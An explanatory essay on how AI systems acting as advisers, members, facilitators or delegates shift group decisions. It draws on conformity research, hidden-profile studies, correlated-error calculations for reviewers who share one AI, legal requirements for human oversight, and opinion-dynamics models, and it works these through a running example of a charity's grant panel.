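# How AI Participants Change Group Decisions, Influence and Deference

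## Group decisions, deference and the roles an AI can take

A group decision is a choice that several people make together, such as a jury's verdict, a hospital team's treatment plan or a committee's award of money. Since the 1950s, social psychologists have studied how members of such groups change one another's judgements. AI systems now also take part by recommending options, writing summaries, joining discussions and sometimes negotiating for a particular person. An AI participant is any AI system whose messages or proposals enter a group's decision process.

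*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes how early AI systems gave recommendations or reasons to individuals, who kept the final say. In individual review, an AI makes a recommendation and one person accepts or rejects it. Newer systems work inside groups, where the outcome depends on who speaks and who influences whom. A negotiated decision results from exchanges among several parties with different information, rights and interests.

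Suppose a small medical charity can fund one of two research projects, A or B. Three reviewers discuss them: a clinician, a statistician and a patient representative. A director, who outranks the reviewers and picks next year's panel, approves the award.

Under individual review, an AI scores both applications and the director accepts or rejects its advice. The AI's influence would be measured by counting how often the director follows that advice. When the panel sees the same scores, the statistician finds them plausible and opens by backing B. The clinician had leaned towards A, but once trained with B's lead scientist and is glad not to argue. The patient representative sees two experts agree and drops an objection. The director receives a unanimous recommendation and signs. The AI may have changed the outcome before the director saw the recommendation, and the director's record of accepting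 and rejecting advice would not show it.

Influence is the change that one participant causes in another person's or a group's decision. If all three reviewers would have picked B anyway, the scores had no influence, however often people quoted them. Researchers have equations for how influence spreads through a group, which build on older psychological research.

### Why people yield

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who said aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter, and these students all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People who match the lines alone err less than 1 per cent of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of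 their choices. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded.

Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but larger majorities, up to 15 people, added little. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter, and even a dissenter whose answers were more wrong than the majority's reduced them to 9 per cent. When a truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, the subjects' errors rose sharply again.

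Judging lines on a card is very different from awarding a grant, and the subjects had nothing to gain from answering correctly. Franzen and Mader (2023) addressed both concerns in *The power of social influence*, a replication with 202 students in Bern. Their subjects erred 33 per cent of the time when judging lines, and 25 per cent when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc. They then answered yes-or-no political questions. When the experimenters' helpers said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the helpers said no. Over five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The political questions resemble a funding choice more closely than the lines do, since nobody can check the answer by looking. However, a franc is a small reward, so the study does not show how larger sums would affect conformity.

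Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards. Of those who had yielded, some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right," and others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Many suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway.

In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave names to the two motives mixed up in these answers. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is influence to conform to what others expect, which in a meeting often comes down to not wanting to stand out. They ran Asch's task with variations, and counted errors over 24 rounds on which the other participants were wrong:

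- Subjects who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 errors on average.
- Subjects who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.92.
- Subjects behind the same partitions, whose group could win theatre tickets for accuracy, made 12.47.

A shared goal doubled the errors, even though the prize was for being right. Seven of the fifteen subjects in the prize condition said they felt an obligation to the group. A simple precaution reduced errors. Subjects without a group prize who first wrote their own answer on paper made fewer than three errors on average, whether face to face or behind partitions.

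Deutsch and Gerard also remarked that a "measuring or computing machine" can influence a person in much the same way as another observer, and that one could hardly call this influence normative except very indirectly. An AI participant may have this indirect normative influence. A reviewer has no need to please a scoring system, but may well dislike being the last to hold out against its score once two colleagues have accepted it, or once the director has made it known that the system was expensive.

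### Going along, changing one's mind and deferring

Someone who votes for B may not believe in B. Compliance is going along outwardly while keeping one's private view, and conversion is a change in the private view. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, call the private change "acceptance". They link compliance mainly to normative influence and acceptance mainly to informational influence. They cite an experiment by Asch in which conformity fell from 43 per cent when subjects answered in public to 12.5 per cent when they answered in private, against about 1 per cent with no group present. Most of the effect, but not all of it, therefore depended on an audience. Sowden and colleagues point out that this comparison is flawed, because someone who writes in private while everybody else speaks may feel like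 an outsider and resist the group for that reason. In their own experiment, 21 women judged colours under both conditions, and the study found compliance and acceptance in the same people.

Rank also affects how much people conform. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, participants rated abstract images, saw a partner's rating and rated again. They moved towards a superior's preference more than an inferior's, especially when their answers were public. A director who praises the AI's scores at the start of a meeting could therefore get three votes for B when very few of the voters believe it is the right choice.

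Conversion can come about by argument or by deference. Suppose the AI's report notes that project A's budget counts one salary twice. If the statistician opens the budget, finds the error and marks A down, that is persuasion, and the same remark from anyone else would have worked as well. If the statistician marks A down without looking, because the AI did, that is deference, which means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, in place of one's own assessment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) attributes deference to perception, since people rely on an entity that they see as more capable than themselves. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the statistician would still have a reason to mark A down if the AI turned out to be unreliable. A statistician who was persuaded would still have the double-counted salary as a reason, while one who deferred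 would have none.

Deference is not always a mistake. Philosophers have a serious argument for it, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out before rejecting its conclusion. If a source is right more often than you are, then mixing your own reasons with its verdict will tend to drag accuracy down, so you should replace your reasons with the verdict altogether. Lange objects that even a source with an excellent record may not have considered everything you know. With an AI, whose reasoning is often opaque, users may wrongly assume that it has. He would have people treat the output as one reason among others. They should hold back from deferring in four cases:

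- The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring error.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, on Lange's account, they should defer. His rule and the one he rejects will therefore often produce the same vote in ordinary cases. The votes differ when a user knows something that the AI does not, which happens very often in a panel of specialists.

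### How careful people choose wrongly together

A panel can go wrong without any pressure or any misplaced deference. A hidden profile is a task in which the best option shows only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave a three-person case with seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing. With the grant reviewers in the three seats, it looks like this:

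| | Clinician | Statistician | Patient representative | Panel as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A, known to all | a1 | a1 | a1 | 1 fact |
| For A, known to one reviewer | a2, a3 | a4, a5 | a6, a7 | 6 facts |
| For B, known to all | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 facts |
| Count | 3 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 4 for B | 7 for A, 4 for B |

The clinician might know that A's team has run a successful pilot (a2), and the patient representative might know that patients helped design the study (a6). Each reviewer weighs three facts for A against four for B and correctly concludes from that evidence that B is better. All three vote for B, so the panel funds the weaker project.

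Group discussion can fail to bring out facts that only some members hold. Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and each rival had four. When every member had read everything, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When his good points were scattered among the members, 18 per cent of 38 groups chose him, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that colleagues might hold different facts. Where the scattered information made one particular rival look best, the share of members who preferred that rival rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. The seven groups that chose the best candidate despite the scattered information all had at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

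Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to what people bring up in discussion. People argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. To isolate the second effect, suppose each reviewer on the grant panel has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know then comes up about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. A reviewer who starts at three against four must hear at least two of the four missing facts before A pulls ahead, which happens only about 35 per cent of the time.

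Shared facts also get repeated, and repetition itself affects judgments. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played recordings about four would-be flatmates to people who listened alone. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. Without repetitions, listeners rated the stronger applicant at about 60 out of 100 and the weaker at 46. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good points and the stronger one's bad points, the ratings were almost equal, at 55 and 56. A second set of listeners, explicitly warned to disregard repetitions, rated the weaker applicant higher, 60 to 55.

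The failure is not limited to students choosing a president. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when every member had all the facts.

An AI that has read only the application files holds only the facts that everyone on the panel in the table shares. It has one fact for A and four for B, so it reasonably recommends B. Each reviewer knows two facts that the AI does not, which is one of Lange's reasons for holding back. But even if every reviewer holds back and weighs the evidence independently, each still has three facts for A and four for B, and all three vote for B. The panel can avoid this mistake only if someone brings out the six facts scattered among the reviewers.

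### Four roles, by what each may do

Whether an AI could help with that depends partly on what the panel allows it to do. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a workshop of social and computer scientists, treats an AI's role, the design of the interaction and the allocation of decision rights as jointly shaping the outcome. Names for roles are plentiful and not very dependable. *Who Does What?* (2026), a catalogue of the roles that people give to language models in decisions, has a "consensus generator", which gathers opinions or helps a group to agree. One of its examples is a "Doctor in Charge" agent that formulates definitive care decisions, which is a good deal more than helping people agree. Permissions make a firmer basis for definitions:

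| Role | Propose an award | Speak in the discussion | Summarise for the group | Vote | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Yes | Only when asked | No | No | No |
| Member | Yes | Yes | As any member may | Yes | For itself, as any member may |
| Facilitator | No | On procedure | Yes | No | No |
| Delegate | Yes, for one person | Yes, for one person | No | If that person allows it | Yes, for one person |

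An AI can advise a grant panel by giving the reviewers a recommendation and leaving the decision to them, or it can join the panel as a fourth member. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes an experimental agent of the second kind, which shared its assessments, discussed them and voted as an equal. The two roles differ partly in responsibility. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one student held that an AI should not count as a team member because it cannot answer for what it says: "A consultant does not need to be responsible for our decision". A panel that gives an AI a vote has to decide who is responsible for that vote when an unsuccessful applicant complains.

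A facilitator runs or summarises the discussion and has no vote. It could ask each reviewer in turn for facts nobody has mentioned yet. It also chooses what goes into the summary, and leaving out a2 and a6 favours B even if the facilitator recommends nothing.

A delegate negotiates or decides on behalf of a particular person. If the statistician cannot attend, a delegate might accept B this year in return for a promise that A goes first next year. Experiments on this role are fairly scarce. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of over 100 experiments on people working with AI, and only a small subset of them handed over decision authority in any structured way. The paper also warns that delegating shared tasks can disrupt the awareness that people use to coordinate and read one another's intentions. If the clinician and the patient representative were offered that trade, they would have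 to guess whether the idea came from the statistician or the software.

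## Mapping how an organisation reaches a decision

An AI without a vote can still settle most of a decision if its output arrives early enough. Suppose the charity received forty applications, an AI ranked them, and a programme officer passed the top two, A and B, to the panel. The ranking would have eliminated thirty-eight projects before any reviewer opened a file.

A map of the decision brings such early steps into view. The best material for one is a decision that the organisation has already made, pieced together from emails, drafts and minutes, because an organisation chart shows who reports to whom and very little about who read what. Each person gets a point on the map, and so does each AI output. An arrow runs to a person from everything that person read or heard before acting. Each person also gets a label for what they did:

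| Function | Who performs it | What they pass on | AI output they have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply facts | Applicants and reviewers | Application files, and what each reviewer knows | None |
| Set the agenda | Programme officer | A shortlist of two out of forty | Ranking of all forty |
| Draft | Programme officer | A two-page summary of each project | First drafts of both summaries |
| Propose | Clinician, statistician, patient representative | A recommended award | Scores for A and B |
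| Veto | Finance officer | Approval of the budget, or an objection | None |
| Sign | Director | The award | The summaries |

If we trace the arrows back from the director's signature, we find that AI output reaches the director through the shortlist, the summaries and all three reviewers. Only the finance officer comes to the director without having read any of it, and the finance officer looks only at the budget. The director hears several people agree but cannot tell how much of that agreement came from a single source.

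*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) identifies three points where AI enters an organisation's decisions: triaging incoming cases, proposing extra options, and summarising long material. The grant map includes triage and summarising, both of which come before the step that individual review would examine. The paper also distinguishes a prediction, which is one input among others, from a language model's recommendation, which is a proposed action with reasons. Someone who receives a proposed action has less left to do, and perhaps less reason to start by reading the files.

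Arrows do not show what people are allowed to do or what happens to them afterwards. For that, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, borrow seven kinds of rule from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how institutions work in practice. Each turns into a question for the grant panel:

- **Position** rules set out the roles and what each may do. Whose job is it to question the AI?
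- **Boundary** rules govern entry and exit. Who checked the AI before it joined, and who can remove it?
- **Aggregation** rules turn several views into one decision. Must all the reviewers agree?
- **Information** rules determine what each participant knows. Does the director know who saw the scores?
- **Payoff** rules attach rewards and sanctions. What happens to a reviewer who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong?
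- **Scope** rules limit the possible outcomes. Could the panel fund the project ranked thirtieth?
- **Choice** rules limit what a person can do at a given moment. Can the statistician ask for a delay?

Morgan and colleagues apply the rules to hospital care in England and Wales, using published literature rather than their own fieldwork. They find that teams do most of the oversight there. Senior doctors question junior ones, partly to hear the reasoning behind a recommendation, and juniors are often reluctant to question back. Staff with expertise in data and AI rarely hold senior posts, and the health service's pay scale classes them as administrative or clerical. The people best able to challenge an AI may therefore have the least standing to do so. They propose the term "team in the loop" to replace the usual "human in the loop".

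### What four theories lead one to expect

Organisational theorists have long disagreed about what a map of an organisation's decision process would show. Their theories all predate AI participants, so what follows about AI is extrapolation, but it is useful for deciding where to look when making such a map.

In the early 1960s the sociologist Anselm Strauss and his colleagues studied psychiatric hospitals and found that formal rules settled little about who did what for which patient. Doctors, nurses, attendants and patients bargained over it, and their agreements lapsed and had to be renewed. Strauss called the result a negotiated order. On this view, the role a charity writes down for its AI is a starting point for negotiation. Reviewers will come to informal understandings about when they may ignore the scores, who may quote them against whom, and whether a busy colleague may read the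 summary instead of the file. A map of the charity's decision-making drawn at launch would be out of date by the next funding round.

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described an organisation as a coalition of people whose goals conflict. Its members rarely reconcile those goals, but attend to them one at a time, use side payments to win each other's support, and stop searching once they find an option everybody can accept. Members of such an organisation will fight over an AI's instructions. The charity's statistician wants the AI's score to reward sample size, and the patient representative wants it to reward benefit to patients. Before the AI came, the charity could favour rigour one year and patients the next without saying how it weighed one against the other. To use a single weighted score, it has to state those weights. That might be more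 honest, but it could also reopen a dispute that the old vagueness had helped it avoid.

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", such as universities, where preferences are unclear, nobody quite understands how the work gets done, and people drift in and out of meetings. In these organisations, people look for problems to fit a solution as often as they look for solutions to a problem, and decisions depend on which problems, solutions and people happen to be present at the time. An AI system is a good example of a solution that people find new problems for. A charity that buys one to sort applications may soon use it to score finalists as well, because it is already there. The model also suggests that where attendance is patchy, an AI participant with a contribution ready for every meeting gains influence relative to people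 who miss half of them.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz started from the opposite assumption about goals. Their members all want the same thing and differ only in judgement. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) treats an organisation's architecture as a matter of who gathers which information and who passes what to whom, which is more or less the map above. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, then compare three arrangements:

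- In a committee, every member evaluates every project, and a project passes if enough of them approve it.
- In a hierarchy, a project moves up only if the level below approved it, so it needs everyone's approval.
- In a polyarchy, a project passes as soon as any one member approves it.

Requiring more approvals rejects more bad projects, but also more good ones. It also takes more work. If each of two people approves a bad project 20 per cent of the time, a committee spends two evaluations on it, while a hierarchy spends 1.2 on average, because the second person sees only what the first approved. Sah and Stiglitz show that costly evaluation favours hierarchies and polyarchies over committees, and that when members cost less, committees should be larger and require more approvals. They also show that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it faces are worse. So if AI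 makes evaluation cheap, their model points towards large committees in which every member evaluates every project. If AI also makes weak applications easy to write, that is another reason in their model to require more approvals.

They remark that error-free selection would be easy if evaluation were free. Their formula gives this result by multiplying the members' error rates together, which is correct only when the members err independently. An AI can make evaluation cheap by giving every member the same answer, but then their errors are no longer independent and the formula doesn't apply.

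### Two reviewers and one AI

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly approve 20 per cent of bad grant applications, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, a bad application passes 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, it passes 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), because it fails only when both reject it.

Now both reviewers consult the same AI, which also approves 20 per cent of bad grants. Each reviewer independently follows the AI with probability 0.8 and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is as good as before. Each reviewer's error rate is still 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20, but the pair's error rate changes. We can see this by considering the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

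- When the AI is wrong, a reviewer errs by following it (0.8), or by ignoring it and making the same mistake alone (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). That comes to 0.84 for one reviewer and 0.84² = 0.7056 for both.
- When the AI is right, a reviewer errs only by ignoring it and being wrong alone, with probability 0.04. Both do so with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
- The AI is wrong on a fifth of bad grants, so both reviewers approve with probability 0.2 × 0.7056 + 0.8 × 0.0016 = 0.1424.
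- At least one approves with probability 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.1424 = 0.2576.

The share of bad grants that pass rises from 4 to 14.2 per cent under the strict rule and falls from 36 to 25.8 per cent under the lenient one. In general, if everyone's error rate is *e* and each reviewer follows the AI with probability *c*, both reviewers err with probability *e*² + *c*²*e*(1 − *e*). The second term is the correlated error, the mistakes people make together because they rely on the same source.

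Good grants complete the picture. Suppose that the reviewers and the AI also wrongly reject 20 per cent of those:

| Rule | Bad grants approved, no AI | Bad grants approved, shared AI | Good grants rejected, no AI | Good grants rejected, shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 4% | 14.2% | 36% | 25.8% |
| Either is enough | 36% | 25.8% | 4% | 14.2% |

With equal numbers of good and bad applications, the charity decides a fifth of them wrongly in every case. The AI leaves that error rate unchanged but leads to more of the mistakes that the charity's chosen rule was meant to prevent. An organisation asks for two signatures to avoid bad grants. A second independent signature cuts the share of bad applications that pass from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, but a second signature from someone who uses the same AI cuts it only to 14.2 per cent. Adding a third signatory who also uses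 the AI lowers it to 11.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for three independent reviewers.

A better AI would need an error rate of about 5.5 per cent before the two reviewers did as well on bad grants as they did unaided. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each reviewer's own error rate drops to 12 per cent, but 7.2 per cent of bad grants still pass, which is more than without the AI. That same AI cuts the share of good grants they lose from 36 per cent to 16.8 per cent, so whether to use it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one reviewer never sees the AI's output, directly or through the other, the two err independently again, and only 4 per cent of bad grants pass even with the original AI.

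Someone further along the chain, such as the director, will find this hard to notice, because the two signatures look the same with or without a shared AI. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the chance that a unanimous panel is right, when its members err independently, as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*K*), where *p* is each member's chance of being right, *q* the chance of being wrong and *K* the number of members. For two reviewers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 94 per cent. With the shared AI, and half the applications good, it is 84 per cent, not much better than the 80 per cent for one signature. The paper cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent, so a director would probably be too confident.

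Disagreement, the usual sign of a mistake, also becomes rarer. Two independent reviewers disagree on 32 per cent of bad grants, compared with 11.5 per cent for two who share the AI. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a model of organisations that mix people and AI agents, includes procedures in which a human arbiter intervenes only when the reviews conflict. If the reviewers shared an AI, that arbiter would see far fewer of the bad grants.

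In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how strongly language models err together. They collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truth of answers. They assumed that a hidden score lies behind each vote and estimated the correlation between the scores for each pair of votes. When they asked one model the same thing several times, the median correlation was 1.00, so a second opinion from the same model added almost nothing. Between openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. At that level, two models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would both approve about 10 per cent of bad proposals. If the clinician and the statistician each consulted a different model, and followed it as before,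 about 7.8 per cent of bad grants would pass. This is much better than 14.2 per cent, but still nearly double the figure for independent reviewers.

Li and Hai also prove that the pattern in the table is general. As errors become more correlated, a rule requiring unanimous approval lets in more bad proposals and a rule requiring only one approval rescues fewer good ones, until every rule gives the same result as a single judge. In their data, though, allowing for correlation helped less than choosing the number of required approvals according to how harmful each kind of mistake is. Simple majority voting lost 60.25 points, choosing the number this way reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. An organisation that has never considered which mistake is worse should do that first.

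There is little direct evidence on how people decide when they share an AI's assessment, but *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) offers a small example. Four reviewers who rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, but the reviewers who shared a critique disagreed much less. With only four ratings in each group, this difference could be due to chance, so the study illustrates how a shared AI assessment could reduce disagreement but can't measure the effect.

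### How advice becomes authority

Office procedure can change the rate at which reviewers follow the AI, even if nobody's opinion of the AI changes. The calculation omits this effect because it treats the rate as a fact about the reviewers. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) imagine an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations are the default, and staff must justify any departure. The AI has far more influence in the second office, although it is equally capable in both.

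Yasseri and colleagues use the example to separate four things that people tend to confuse. Trust is what someone expects of the system, and reliance is whether they use its output. Authority is the right to decide that the organisation gives the output, along with the expectation that people will comply. Legitimacy is whether people think that arrangement is proper. Staff may have to follow a system they distrust, so a survey of the grant reviewers' trust in the AI could miss most of its influence.

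Suppose the charity starts to require a written explanation from any reviewer who departs from the AI's score, and reviewers then follow the score 95 per cent of the time, up from 80. With the original AI, the share of bad grants that both reviewers approve rises from 14.2 to 18.4 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that the AI would approve alone. Making the AI's score the default can be justified when the AI is clearly better than the staff. If it were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the same procedure would approve 4.6 per cent of bad grants and reject 6.9 per cent of good ones, far better than two unaided reviewers would do. But the procedure applies however accurate the AI is, and if reviewers seldom depart from its scores, the charity has little chance of finding out how accurate it is.

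Advice can also lose its conditions as it moves up an organisation, even when each step is done competently. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, follows an analysis from an analyst to an AI summary, then to a manager's briefing and an executive's signature. Reviewers might rank option A first provided that the pilot results hold for older patients. The summary then reads "A ranks first, with some uncertainty about older patients", and the briefing reads "A ranks first". Hill calls this loss qualification attrition, and calls its result a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds the person signing can see and challenge. A briefing's length is no guide to whether the reader will find the condition that matters. Hill also points out that a recommendation can take effect without anybody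 clearly deciding to adopt it.

Hill offers a theory without data, and the two offices are a thought experiment. Documented cases come from older and simpler systems. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, describes several. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort the unemployed into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims, staff were formally responsible for checking each debt notice, but management set targets for the number of notices,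 and many staff sent them out without proper review. A map based on either organisation's formal rules would have shown a person with a veto, but not the pressures that discouraged its use.

### What the law assumes about the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe its purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The article calls for overseers who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements describe individual review, in which one person has the knowledge and authority to reject what the system produces.

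The article requires more than one person in one case, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Checking separately keeps the two from influencing each other, but the match on the screen can still influence both. In that respect they are like the two grant reviewers.

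The EDPS paper is much more sceptical about the overseer, and disclaims any legal interpretation. It defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Most of it then goes to assumptions that it regards as unsafe: that operators have real authority, that they know what to do, that explanations help them, that automation leaves their judgement alone, and that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. Where operators lean heavily on recommendations, it would have organisations presume that the system is deciding by itself and protect people accordingly. It takes from earlier research four conditions for effective oversight:

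- The system gives the operator a means to intervene.
- The operator has the information needed to judge its output.
- The operator is free to override it.
- The operator intends to do the job properly, and is not merely serving a target.

The charity's director could meet all four conditions and still sign a bad award. The director can refuse, has the summaries, fears nobody and means well. The three reviewers' agreement misleads the director because each of them saw the same score. One could extend the condition about information to include who had read what before forming a view. The EDPS does not go that far, though it does recommend that organisations involve affected groups in designing such systems.

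Gaube and colleagues divide the overseer's job among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for declining performance over many cases, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. This catches errors that no single case reveals, but it leaves out how colleagues influence the radiologist. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, doubts that "the" overseer is a single role. He finds that the law variously treats the overseer as the final decision-maker, the operator of a system, or an input in a supply chain, and that each version distributes control and liability differently. An organisation that appoints an overseer to satisfy the law should know which version it is getting because, in his account, managers also use such rules to arrange who takes the blame.

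### The case for individual review

Individual review has advantages. An unsuccessful applicant can learn who decided and ask that person why. Following earlier work, Hill describes accountability as a relation in which someone owes an account to a forum that can question them. A forum can question one named person more easily than a panel. One reviewer is also quicker and cheaper than three, and Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that committees spend hours of work and suffer delays in reaching agreement. A person who reviews alone also avoids the pressure from a majority that Asch found.

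The two-reviewer calculation also shows that if both reviewers consult the same AI, the second doubles the work and stops fewer than six bad grants in a hundred. The charity might then do better with one careful reviewer who has enough time.

The main argument against individual review is that the decision is often made elsewhere. Individual review also conveniently puts the blame on the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so. Overseers who are free to act may still favour their employer. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones,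 and they tended to put their company's interests first.

This is a stronger argument against describing a decision as individual review than against having one person sign it. In English hospitals, a team works out the treatment, and each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant. A charity can likewise keep its director's signature, provided the director learns how the recommendation was reached. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026), which is mainly about organisations of AI agents, suggests specifying which AI outputs may enter human work and what evidence and statements of uncertainty must accompany them. The grant panel could do this by adding a line to the award form stating which reviewers had seen the AI's score before they made up their minds.

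## Calculating how far an AI moves a group's conclusion

People in a discussion often adjust their views more than once as they hear from one another, so an AI's view can reach someone through colleagues who have read it. Mathematical models of opinion change track these adjustments round by round to estimate the AI's influence weight. A participant's influence weight is the share of the group's final view that comes from that participant's starting view.

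Suppose the three reviewers score project B out of 100 before they meet. The clinician gives it 30, the statistician 40 and the patient representative 50. The charity funds projects with an average score of at least 50, so it would not fund B. The AI gives B 80.

### Averaging round by round

The simplest model is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their view with a weighted average of all the current views, including their own:

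*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s view after *t* rounds, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* puts on participant *j*, and Σⱼ sums over all participants. The weights lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1 for each person, and never change.

Without the AI, reviewers who weight one another equally all arrive at 40 after one round and stay there. With the AI, each reviewer gives it a weight of 0.3 and splits the other 0.7 equally among the three reviewers, themselves included. The AI gives a score of 80 every round. Each reviewer's new score is 0.7 times the panel's mean plus 0.3 times 80, so the mean rises from 40 to 52, 60.4 and 66.3 over the first three rounds and tends to 80. Each round closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap between the mean and 80. B clears the bar after the first round, and after eleven rounds the panel is within a point of the AI's score.

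In the long run the AI's influence weight is therefore 100 per cent, although nobody gives it more than 0.3. A weight of 0.1 would also take the panel to 80, but more slowly. This happens because the AI never changes its answer while the others keep changing theirs, and an equally inflexible human would have the same effect.

The AI can still influence a reviewer who ignores it but listens to colleagues. If the clinician gives the AI no weight and averages the three reviewers' scores, the mean rises from 40 to 48 to 54.4 and still tends to 80, because the other two pass on the AI's view. If the clinician stays at 30 whatever anyone says, the other two settle at about 58 instead of 80.

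### Keeping part of a first view

Most people give up their first view less readily than this. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the model in 1990 so that people stay partly anchored to where they began:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ(0)

The new symbol *λ*ᵢ is person *i*'s susceptibility, which is the weight they give to the discussion as a whole, and *x*ᵢ(0) is their initial view. A susceptibility of 1 reduces the model to DeGroot's, while someone with a susceptibility of 0 never changes their view.

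If each reviewer keeps half the weight on their own first score, the mean rises from 40 to 46, then to 48.1, and settles near 49.2, so B now just misses the bar. The reviewers' scores also remain different, at 44.2, 49.2 and 54.2, whereas in DeGroot's model they all converge on the same score.

The clinician's final score is made up of 59 per cent their own first score, 9 per cent each colleague's and 23 per cent the AI's. Of the AI's 23 percentage points, 15 come directly from the AI and 8 come through panel scores that the AI has already moved. A clinician who reported exactly how much attention they paid to the AI would therefore still leave out about a third of its influence.

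When everyone has the same susceptibility *λ* and gives the AI the same weight *β*, the influence weight of an AI that never moves is *λβ*/(1 − *λ*(1 − *β*)). The table gives this share, with the panel's final mean in brackets:

| Weight kept on first view (1 − *λ*) | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.3 | *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (80) | 100% (80) | 100% (80) |
| 0.1 | 47% (58.9) | 73% (69.2) | 82% (72.7) |
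| 0.25 | 23% (49.2) | 47% (58.9) | 60% (64.0) |
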